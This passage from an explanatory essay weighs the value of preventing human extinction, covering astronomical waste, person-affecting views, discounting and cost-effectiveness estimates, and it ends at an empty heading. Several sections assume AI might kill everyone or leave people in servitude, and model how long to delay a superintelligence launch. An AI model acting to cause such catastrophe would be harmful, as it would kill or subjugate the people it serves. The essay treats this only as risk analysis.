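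The case for haste in 2003 relied on humanity's future ending at a date that technology does not affect, because the stars will burn out on the same schedule however early people reach them. Forethought leaves open whether humanity's end is more likely to come from outside causes or from its own inventions, but doubts that faster progress in general would make humanity safer. Natural disasters pose little risk of extinction, so earlier protection against them would not help much, while technology appears to have created larger risks.

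According to the EA Forum entry, new technology is the main source of existential risk, and faster development matters far more for its effect on that risk, whether it raises or lowers it, than for its effect on when space settlement begins. A delay can do far more good than harm if it gives people time to test a dangerous technology, but it can be disastrous if it leaves them exposed to some other danger. Changing the order in which technologies arrive may work better than changing the overall pace, for instance by developing vaccines before engineered diseases.

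### How "astronomical waste" changed its meaning

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, as his subtitle, *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, shows. Many later writers use it for the loss from extinction. The shift is understandable because Bostrom concluded that extinction was the greater concern. By 2007, Peter was already summarizing the paper as an argument for preventing extinction. The entry *Astronomical waste* on the discussion site LessWrong defines the term as the opportunities people miss by not colonizing the universe, which could cover both settling late and never settling.

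The EA Forum entry gives examples of the newer use of "astronomical waste", to mean the loss from extinction. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction would be an astronomical waste. The entry suggests calling this loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay. Ord estimates that the loss from extinction would be about 5 billion times the loss from a year's delay.

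On the total view, Bostrom's case for speed also rested on astronomical numbers of future lives. The chance that faster technology might save people now alive became important only in the second half of his paper, where he set the total view aside. Later accounts have changed this part of his argument too. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* presents him as weighing the few billion present lives that faster technology might save against the more than 10^23 lives that a spacefaring future could support.

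## What follows if only present people count?

A person-affecting view leaves out nearly all the lives in Bostrom's astronomical totals, because those people will exist only if humanity survives and spreads. In the second half of the 2003 paper, Bostrom asked what a utilitarian who holds this view should do. His answer depends on whether anyone now alive could live to enjoy the abundance that advanced technology might bring.

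### If nobody now alive will see the abundance

If only present people count, extinction would mean that they lose only the rest of their ordinary lives. Bostrom put this loss at 40 years for each of about six billion people, or 240 billion life-years. That would be a terrible disaster, but he thought it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be very important but would not outrank every other cause, and the best cause for a particular person would depend on where their help did the most good.

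Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what it would cost to save those life-years. There were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so sudden extinction would cost each of them roughly 32.5 years. Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, the same in every year, and a project that lowers it by a hundredth for $1 billion a year. Each year's spending then removes one chance in a million:

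7.6 billion × 32.5 × 0.000001 = 247,000 life-years

That is about $4,000 per life-year. Lewis used ranges for the inputs instead of single figures and got costs from $1,500 to $26,000, with an average of $9,200. The best global health charities save a life-year for much less, but rich countries' health services pay more for an additional life-year.

The result depends on the guess about what $1 billion buys. One commenter instead assumed that AI had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within fifty years, and that $1 billion of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk. The cost of saving a whole life then falls to $125, compared with at least $3,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. So someone who cares only about present people could still put existential risk first, but because of a forecast about AI rather than the size of the future.

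It also matters when the money is spent. If only people alive now count, preventing extinction in ten years' time is worth less than preventing it today, because some of them will have died by then and people born in the meantime do not count.

### If some of them might live to see it

Bostrom thought present people had a non-negligible chance of reaching the age of abundance, because researchers might learn to stop aging or technology might advance very suddenly. He argued that putting the probability below 1 percent would be overconfident, given the poor record of technology forecasts.

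Even a 1 percent chance of living for a billion years has an expected value of 10 million years, far more than the 40 years left in an ordinary life. Bostrom accepted that extra wealth adds little to the well-being of someone who is already rich, but he saw no clear reason why extra years or greater mental powers should lose their value in the same way.

If only present people count, speed matters as well as safety, because people die of old age while they wait, and their descendants' lives do not make up for those deaths. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He gave no formula, but one is easy to derive.

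Let *p* be the probability that the new technology kills everyone when it arrives, and *m* the proportion of present people who die of other causes each year. If the technology arrives now, a present person has a chance of 1 − *p* of benefiting. If it arrives a year later with a lower risk *q*, that person must survive both the year and the arrival, so the chance is (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*). The delay helps if the second figure is larger than the first, which works out as roughly:

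*p* − *q* > *m*(1 − *p*)

About 170,000 people die every day, or 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. If the risk is 10 percent, a year's delay must therefore remove about 0.7 percentage points of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 50 percent, 0.4 points are enough, because the people who die during the delay lose a smaller chance of surviving the risk. On the total view, a year's delay was worthwhile if it removed about one part in a billion, so the requirement is now millions of times stricter. It is still not very strict, since a year of work that lowered the risk from 20 to 19 percent would meet it.

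Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, applied a similar rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. For someone concerned with humanity as a whole, the background risk is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity. A selfish person adds the chance of dying of old age, and should therefore accept a more dangerous launch. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity.

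### Should future people be left out?

The argument for leaving out people who might never exist starts from the premise that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Beckstead traces this argument to the philosopher Jan Narveson in 1967. The philosopher John Broome supplied the other premise, that someone who never exists cannot be worse off for it because there is no such person. Together, these premises imply that an extra happy child, like the sixth person on the island, does not make the world better.

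Beckstead objects that this reasoning also implies there would be nothing bad about conceiving a child whose short life would contain nothing but pain. If never existing cannot be worse for the happy child, it cannot be better for this one either. Hardly anyone accepts that implication, so many defenders adopt an *asymmetry*, on which miserable lives make an outcome worse but happy lives do not make it better.

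The philosopher Melinda Roberts defends the asymmetry by arguing that a miserable child has a complaint about being born, while a happy child who is never born does not exist to complain. Beckstead replies that the happy child, if born, would have something to be glad about, and he sees no reason to count complaints but ignore gladness.

He also thinks the asymmetry goes wrong in particular cases:

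- A mother can have a child with a 99.99 percent chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01 percent chance of a life not worth living, or a child whose life is certain to be neutral. The first option can only count against itself, so she should choose the second.
- In one future, nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a few people have a painful disease that makes life not worth living. In the other, nobody exists. The empty future comes out better.

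The case of the two futures is a particular problem for anyone who hoped to show that extinction matters less. If good future lives count for nothing and bad ones count in full, extinction starts to look desirable. Commenters on Lewis's estimate noticed the same problem, and one wrote that a committed believer in this asymmetry should probably want to increase existential risk.

A more moderate view gives future people some weight, but less than present people. Beckstead tests this with a case of Parfit's in which a government can fund only one of two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women so that their children are born without a disability. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different children without the disability. Most people think the programmes are equally good if they prevent the same number of disabilities. But if people whose existence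 depends on the choice count for half, the second programme must prevent twice as many to be as good as the first.

The moderate view changes very little for existential risk. If future people counted for only 1 percent as much as present people, the 10^16 future lives possible on Earth would still count as much as 10^14 present lives, which is more than ten thousand times today's population. Existential risk reduction would lose its priority only on a view that gives good future lives no weight, or almost none.

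Beckstead admits that the total view also has problems. A philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have. The children would gain sight and all the other good things in life, so the total view seems to favor paying the couples. Most people think the philanthropist should help the blind. Person-affecting views explain why, since the blind people need help and people who will never exist do not.

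Defenders can also improve on the views Beckstead attacks. He omitted some, including a 2012 proposal by the philosopher Christopher Meacham that pairs people in one outcome with counterparts in another. A healthy child born later can then count as better off than the disabled child who would have been born sooner, which resolves the problem of the medical programmes. But if there is no later generation, there is no one to pair, and pairing does not by itself make that a loss.

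Another reply is that people now alive want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. If their wishes count as well as their happiness, someone who holds a person-affecting view can condemn extinction for their sake. This reply works for Beckstead's example of terrorists who spread a virus that makes everyone sterile, but not for his example in which everyone happily agrees to have no more children. In the second case, a defender of the view has to say that nothing bad has happened, much as some of Parfit's optimists might say about people who choose thousand-year lives and no descendants.

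Beckstead's cases make the strict view hard, though not impossible, to accept, and Lewis thinks most people should be uncertain about questions like these. That uncertainty matters little to a donor, because existential risk reduction is a good cause on most person-affecting views and an overwhelmingly important one on the total view. It matters more to someone deciding how fast to develop a dangerous technology, because the two views can imply opposite choices.

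### The trade-off for AI

The economist Charles Jones has compared the growth AI might bring with the chance that it kills everyone. He presented two models in a lecture at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton series. In the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The planner in the model decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

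For example, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year then adds 10 percent of a year's consumption to each later year, while the expected loss from the risk is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, so it is worth continuing. But as people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, so the expected loss from the risk grows.

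If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the harms catch up with the benefits after about 40 years, when the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4 percent.

The planner accepts much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because rich people gain little from more consumption but a great deal from more years of life, which are also what extinction would take away.

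Jones's simpler model treats AI as the only source of growth, so stopping gives up later growth altogether instead of postponing it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding growth from other sources and the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

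Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the person-affecting side of his 2003 argument and worked it out in numbers. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as:

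(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent if the technology would let people expect to live for 1,400 more years. If they could expect only 60 more years, the limit would be 33 percent.

But people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for how long to wait if every year of life counts equally.

| Proportion of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
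|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done. It is often also short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting longer would add little safety.

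Many of the short waits depend on a simplification. To match an average of 40 years of remaining life, Bostrom assumes that one person in forty, or 2.5 percent, dies every year. The actual figure is 0.75 percent, since most people now alive will die decades from now. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, deaths during that year offset the full 2 points (2.5 percent × 0.8), so there is almost no reason to wait. At the actual rate, they offset only 0.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 7 percent, which takes around ten years. That is far longer than eight months, though the figure is rough because present people will die at a rising rate as they grow older.

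The results also depend heavily on the assumptions about value. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the distant centuries of extra life then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. If extra years lose some of their value as life gets longer, the best wait becomes 4.4 years.

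Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from the time after. He expects safety to improve quickly once researchers have the system to test, and then more slowly. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for the five years after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it is 1.3 years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The figure of 1.3 years recurs in his results because that is when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the recommended pause depends largely on a guess about how fast safety research will progress.

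He does not treat these results as policy advice. He warns that a badly designed pause could become permanent, or drive development underground or into the military. The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk is 10 percent, someone with a 5 percent chance of dying this year should wait only if a year's delay removes at least 4.5 percentage points of that risk. For a healthy 20-year-old, a reduction of 0.06 points would be enough. Giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many of the old and sick, would usually favor an earlier launch.

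All of this assumes that everyone receives the longer life. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader asked what would follow if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received it. The average gain would then be about four hours per person, which would justify almost no risk. Other readers objected that Bostrom assigned no probability to an anti-aging breakthrough without superintelligence. He did model the effect of such a breakthrough, and agreed that it would be a reason to wait longer. The calculation also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

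In *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only existing people, and mostly counts their well-being instead of what they want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Responding to similar complaints on LessWrong, Bostrom said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, and that people can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it.

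Oliver Habryka, another critic in that discussion, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. He thought people do care about the future of humanity, and cited policies for storing nuclear waste over hundreds of years. An opponent replied that falling birth rates and everyday politics suggest people care much more about the living.

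Even modest concern for later generations would change the results. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Present people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

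## Does discounting the future make extinction a small loss?

People who care about later generations may still give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a constant rate, this shrinks even an endless future to a modest size. A bank deposit of $100 at 5 percent interest pays $5 a year forever, so an endless income of $5 a year is worth $100 today, or only 20 years of payments. If every year of the future is equally good and the discount rate is *r*:

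present value of an endless future = 1/*r* years

The future is then worth as much as 100 undiscounted years at a discount rate of 1 percent, and 20 at 5 percent. Parfit's billion years give almost the same totals, because at these rates the years after the first few centuries add almost nothing.

Some of those years belong to people already alive. Suppose that the population stays constant, that present people have 40 years left on average, and that their number falls steadily to zero over the next 80 years. Extinction today then costs the following, in discounted years of life for each person now alive:

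| Discount rate | Total loss | Lost by present people | Lost by future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 40 | Nearly all |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 39 | 961 |
| 1% | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| 2% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 5% | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Extinction is a terrible loss at any of these rates. But at 5 percent it is only a third worse than if future people didn't count, so discounting at that rate supports much the same conclusion as a person-affecting view.

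Discounting can also reverse Parfit's ranking, because the survivors of his 99 percent war might need some 460 years to restore the population. At a discount rate of 1 percent, their future has a discounted value of only about 6 years, compared with 100 under peace, so the war causes nearly all of the loss from extinction. At 0.1 percent, the figures are about 700 and 1,000 years, and killing the survivors is again the greater loss.

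### Four reasons to discount

Economists have several reasons for discounting, and most of them concern money. The standard formula, which goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, combines two of them:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. In that case, with 2 percent growth and no pure time preference, the discount rate on money is 2 percent.

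If people grow wealthier over time, that is a reason to value an extra dollar for a future person less, but not to value that person's life less. If anything, losing a richer life is a greater loss.

Opportunity cost is the return people give up when they spend money now instead of investing it. At 5 percent, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century. Someone worried about an asteroid due in 200 years might therefore do better to invest first and build the defences later. But the fund would be useless after extinction, so opportunity cost affects when to pay for prevention, not how large a loss extinction would be.

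Another reason to discount future benefits is that there may be nobody around to receive them. This reason does apply to the lives that extinction would prevent, since some other disaster might have prevented them anyway. Pure time preference also applies to them, for anyone who accepts it.

### Posner's price for extinction

Posner needed a money figure for his cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes. As Parson reports, he counted six billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000:

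12 billion × $50,000 = $600 trillion

The doubling roughly matches the table's figure for a 2 percent discount rate. Counting all 10^16 lives that could still be lived on Earth would make the loss almost a million times larger.

Posner's value of $50,000 per life is harder to defend. Economists usually infer a value of a few million dollars per life from what people pay to avoid small risks. Posner cut this value a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore them. An asteroid two kilometres across might kill 1.5 billion people, and the probability of a strike is about 1 in 250,000 a year. Because that probability is above his threshold, Posner valued these lives at $2 million each, or $3,000 trillion in total. Oddly, this makes the smaller disaster five times as costly as human extinction. Parson found none of Posner's arguments for the cut remotely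 persuasive.

The figure mattered to Posner's view of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A few scientists had discussed whether its collisions might start a chain reaction that would crush the Earth into a small, dense sphere. Posner took the probability to be 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years of operation. Subtracting that from an estimated net benefit of $400 million leaves a net loss of $100 million. But a European team had put the probability at no more than 1 in 500 million, which would reduce the expected loss over ten years to $10 million.

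Posner also worried that refusing to discount would demand too much of people now alive. According to the magazine Resources, he thought spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. If an asteroid large enough to kill everyone has a 1 in 100 million chance of striking each year, his $600 trillion estimate of the cost of extinction justifies spending $6 million a year, close to the $4 million the United States then spent. If each of the 10^16 future lives has the same dollar value he used, the rule justifies spending $5 trillion a year on asteroids alone, more than a tenth of the world's income at the time.

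However, the rule doesn't account for what the money can achieve, and an enormous loss doesn't always justify enormous spending. Parson points out that if no measure lowers a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, and if a cheap measure removes it, there is no reason to spend more than that measure costs.

### Survival probabilities and the Stern Review

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng wanted to treat all generations equally without giving the remote future unlimited weight. In *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization*, Ng (2002) proposed multiplying the welfare of each period by the probability that people will still exist then. If the chance of extinction is *h* every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, which shrinks over time just as a discount factor does. Humanity can then expect to survive about 1/*h* more years.

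Discounting for the risk of extinction also solves a mathematical problem. Without any discounting, two endless good futures may both add up to infinity, so economists cannot say which is better. If the chance of survival falls fast enough over time, both totals are finite.

Discounting for the risk of extinction uses the same arithmetic as pure time preference, but the implications for prevention are very different because people can change the probability of extinction. Suppose they permanently halve a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Without pure time preference, the value of the future doubles from 1,000 years to 2,000. With a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, it rises only from 91 years to 95.

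The *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on climate change, took an approach close to Ng's. Its chief author, the economist Nicholas Stern, rejected pure time preference except to allow for the possibility of extinction, which he set at 0.1 percent a year. That amounts to an almost 1 in 10 chance that humanity dies out within a century. Nordhaus (2006) complained in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that extinction estimates only vaguely justified the number.

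William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the first economic models of climate change, had a larger objection. He imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of the world's output every year from 2200 onwards. By the *Review*'s test, he calculated, people today should be willing to pay 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. He called this completely absurd. (A rough calculation with the 1/*r* formula gives about 8 percent, which is hardly easier to accept.)

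A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction in 2200 would take the same expected share from every later year as the wrinkle, so the *Review*'s reasoning would justify at least as large a payment to prevent it. Paying that much to prevent extinction may sound less absurd than paying it to remove the wrinkle, because removing the wrinkle makes people who are probably much richer than us very slightly richer, whereas preventing extinction lets them live. But the present generation would have to give up just as much.

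Nordhaus also argued that the numbers in the formula should fit the returns people get on their investments. Suppose that capital earns 5 percent a year and consumption grows by 2 percent. Then *δ* must be 3 percent if *η* is 1, the value the *Review* assumed, but only 1 percent if *η* is 2, and zero if *η* is 2.5. Market returns alone therefore can't show whether people have any pure time preference. And even if savers are impatient about their own consumption, it doesn't follow that a life in 2300 matters less than one today.

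The whole dispute left out the prevention of extinction. In the *Review*'s calculations, the 0.1 percent was a fixed external risk, and so a reason to give slightly less weight to the climate of 2200. Ng (2011), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, objected that both sides were weighing present consumption against future consumption and had largely neglected catastrophes that might end the species.

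### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman thought the size of the worst disasters might matter more than the discount rate. His "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that researchers can learn a good deal about ordinary outcomes from a limited number of observations, but very little about extreme ones, so they can't be sure how widely outcomes are spread. Allowing for this uncertainty turns a bell curve into a distribution with a *fat tail*, in which the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases.

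Meanwhile, extra consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer. If *η* is 2, cutting everyone's consumption to a tenth makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much. In a hypothetical example that combines the two effects, a disaster's size is the number of times it divides consumption by ten, and its probability falls with the fourth power of its size.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Relative probability | Value × probability |
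|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1/16 | 625 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1/81 | 12,300 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1/256 | 391,000 |

Each row adds more than the one before, so the total has no limit. More observations make the probabilities fall faster, but with any finite number of them, the value of a dollar eventually rises faster than the probabilities fall. A guaranteed extra dollar for the future is then worth an infinite amount today, whatever the discount rate, because a fixed fraction of infinity is still infinite.

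Weitzman didn't think that society should pay an infinite price. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies, and treated death as a finite loss. To fix its size, he borrowed the idea of the value of a statistical life, which he put at roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. The corresponding figure for civilization, *λ*, would presumably be much higher, and he tried 1,000. If *η* is 2 and the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the largest share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk works out as:

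*pλ* ÷ (1 + *pλ*)

For a 0.5 percent risk, that is 83 percent of consumption (5 ÷ 6) if *λ* is 1,000, but only 33 percent if *λ* is 100. The recommendation depends heavily on *λ*, which nobody knows how to measure, as Weitzman stressed.

With a cap in place, the discount rate matters again. The 83 percent figure is not adjusted for when the catastrophe would happen. If it is 200 years away, a pure time preference of 1 percent lowers the payment to 41 percent of consumption, and a rate of 5 percent lowers it to 0.03 percent. Weitzman acknowledged that under any fixed cap, a sufficiently distant disaster counts for practically nothing.

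Weitzman's main example was a 5 percent chance that the world would warm by more than 10°C within about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He started with studies that gave on average about a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming, then added an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. Estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide have since narrowed, and in 2021 the United Nations climate panel put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C. He thought the theorem might also apply to pandemics, biotechnology or runaway computer systems, though he worried about them less.

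Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), using the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would ruin them.

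To check how fat the tail is, Nordhaus then looked at falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found that very large falls were too rare for the theorem to apply unless *η* was at least 4, about twice Weitzman's figure. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but we can learn little from it about a disaster that strikes every country at once, because those countries still had a functioning world around them, with trade and foreign aid. His stronger point was that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, the harm they would do should not affect how much anyone spends.

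Weitzman had already answered the first version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that he cared more about the basic idea than its mathematical form. He noted that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of formula for the value of consumption. He argued that if the formula gives absurd results in extreme cases, that is a reason to trust those models less.

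In the end, neither economist recommended infinite spending. The theorem is still a reason not to treat a small and uncertain probability of extinction as zero. But it doesn't provide a value for humanity's survival, which Weitzman had to assume.

### Do later people matter less?

Parfit's best-known example against pure time preference is a person who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it injures a child a hundred years later. He thought the harm was just as serious even though the child had not been born when the glass was left. At a discount rate of 5 percent, he noted, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh applies the same rate to the past and finds that Christopher Columbus counts for more than all 8 billion people alive today.

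In a 1992 essay with the economist Tyler Cowen, Parfit argued that each of the usual reasons for discounting concerns something that merely tends to go along with time. If future people will probably be richer, or a prediction is less likely to come true, economists should allow for wealth or probability directly. Broome similarly distinguished goods from well-being. Goods may be worth less in the future because people will have more of them, but this is no reason to discount the well-being people get from them.

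Defenders of a positive discount rate have mostly looked for a justification other than the passage of time. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, bases one on the chance that a policy will make no difference. Economic models leave out many events, and some of these, most obviously extinction, would make the choice between policies irrelevant. Mintz-Woo thinks economists may discount for such an event if it lies outside the model and its aftermath would be equally good or bad whichever policy they had chosen.

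These conditions suit climate policy better than they suit preventing extinction. People planning an asteroid defence can justifiably discount the future for the chance that a plague ends humanity first, because their work would then have been useless. They can't justifiably discount it for the chance of an asteroid strike, since that is the risk they are trying to reduce.

Mintz-Woo shares Posner's worry about excessive demands and writes that without discounting, people today would become "slaves to the future". A small discount rate only partly relieves this worry, since at 0.1 percent, future people still account for 96 percent of the loss from extinction. Parfit answered it more directly by suggesting that there may be a limit to what any generation has to sacrifice. Someone can accept such a limit without pretending that later deaths are less bad or giving up Beckstead's ranking.

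Another defence holds that it is permissible for people to care more about their children than about their great-grandchildren, and perhaps for a whole generation to do the same. Parfit allowed that this could justify giving later generations fewer benefits, but not doing them serious harm, and he thought the discount should stop growing at some point. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has since defended discounting for kinship against Parfit's objections. The strength of this defence depends on whether the discount levels off. If distant descendants always count for at least 1 percent as much as present people, there are enough of them that their interests still outweigh ours. With a constant yearly rate, their weight falls towards zero, but family feeling seems unlikely to follow such a rule for thousands of years.

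### Which discount rates leave extinction first?

Preventing extinction can be worth a great deal of money even if later generations count for nothing. According to Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture, Jones calculated in 2025 that spending 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI can be justified on that assumption, and his baseline figure was above 8 percent. But for existential risk reduction to deserve priority, it must do more good than the best alternatives, and the discount rate can determine whether it does.

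Lewis's hypothetical project removes one chance in a million of extinction for $1 billion. With later generations included, the cost per discounted life-year is about:

- $6,600 at a discount rate of 5 percent
- $1,300 at 1 percent
- $130 at 0.1 percent

On the figures given earlier, using bed nets to save a young child with 60 years left to live costs between $50 and $80 per life-year before discounting. Bed nets are clearly better than the project at discount rates of 1 percent or more, and slightly better at 0.1 percent. The project becomes the better option at around 0.05 percent.

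That threshold depends on Lewis's guess about how much risk $1 billion can remove. If the more hopeful guess about AI safety research mentioned earlier is right, the same money removes a thousand times as much risk, and the project is still the better choice at a 5 percent discount rate. Matheny faced the same problem in 2007, when he gave the cost of preventing extinction at several discount rates.

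Discounting for wealth or opportunity cost does not undermine the priority claim, because neither makes a future life less valuable. Pure time preference removes the astronomical value of the future from the argument even at 0.1 percent a year, because a billion years then count for only about as much as a thousand undiscounted years. Preventing extinction could still come first, but only if prevention is cheap. Weighting future years by the probability that humanity survives to them, as Ng does, has the same effect if the yearly risk stays at 0.1 percent forever. If the risk later falls close to zero, most of the long future's value is restored, whereas a constant pure time preference would keep reducing it however safe humanity became.

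## What did Matheny's cost-effectiveness analysis show?

Matheny searched two large databases of economics and social science research and found almost nothing on the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk. His 2007 paper estimated the cost-effectiveness of an asteroid defence in dollars per life-year, the unit health economists use, so that readers could compare it with a vaccine or a screening programme.

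### The calculation

Matheny started with the size of the future. If humanity lasts as long as its extinct relative *Homo erectus* did, it has about 1.6 million years left. With a steady population of 10 billion, that makes:

1.6 million × 10 billion = 1.6 × 10^16 life-years

He put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century at one in a million. He then supposed that a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids would halve that chance:

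0.5 × 0.000001 × 1.6 × 10^16 = 8 billion expected life-years

Each life-year therefore costs $2.50. US health policymakers commonly accept a cost of $100,000 per life-year, 40,000 times as much. Bed nets also cost more, at $50 to $80 per life-year.

Matheny repeated the calculation for a shorter future and for several ways of discounting:

| How future life-years count | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
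| Equally, for 1.6 million years | $2.50 |
| Equally, but humanity lasts only 1,000 years | $4,000 |
| Discounted at a rate that declines over time | $141 |
| Discounted at 1 percent a year | $40,000 |
| Discounted at 3 percent a year | $120,000 |
| Discounted at 5 percent a year | $200,000 |

At a constant discount rate of 1 percent, the whole future counts for as much as 100 years of 10 billion people, or a trillion life-years. The system would then save an expected 500,000 life-years at $40,000 each. With the declining rate, the future counts for about 28,000 undiscounted years, which is why the cost per life-year stays so low.

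Asteroid defence passes the $100,000 test at a discount rate of 1 percent but not at 3 percent. Bed nets are far cheaper at any of the constant rates, and also if humanity has only 1,000 years left. The table therefore strongly supports buying asteroid defence, but it supports giving extinction risk priority only if one expects a very long future and discounts it little or not at all.

### Why asteroids?

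Matheny chose asteroids because they were the best measured extinction risk, though not the largest. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from craters and telescope surveys. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 US report's estimate of about one impact by a 10 km object every 100 million years, which matches Matheny's figure of one in a million per century.

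Ord estimates the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3 percent over the next century, 30,000 times the risk from asteroids. A $20 billion programme against those pandemics would do as much good as Matheny's asteroid system if it reduced that risk by one part in 60,000, but nobody could tell whether it had done so.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied the same method to biological threats. They assumed 10^16 future life-years and that $250 billion would remove 1 percent of the extinction risk. The cost per life-year ranged from 12.5 cents to $1,600, depending on which of three models they used to estimate the risk. Prevention is cost-effective across that range if the threshold is $100,000 per life-year, but the highest estimate is nearly 13,000 times the lowest, and all of them depend on the assumed 1 percent reduction.

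Extrapolating from asteroids does not solve the problem. AI Impacts, a research group, wanted a rough estimate of the cost of reducing the risk from AI. It scaled up the cost of asteroid defence and got $58 billion a year to lower the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. But that reduction is over a hundred times the entire risk from asteroids, so no amount of spending on asteroid defence could achieve it.

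### How well do the inputs hold up?

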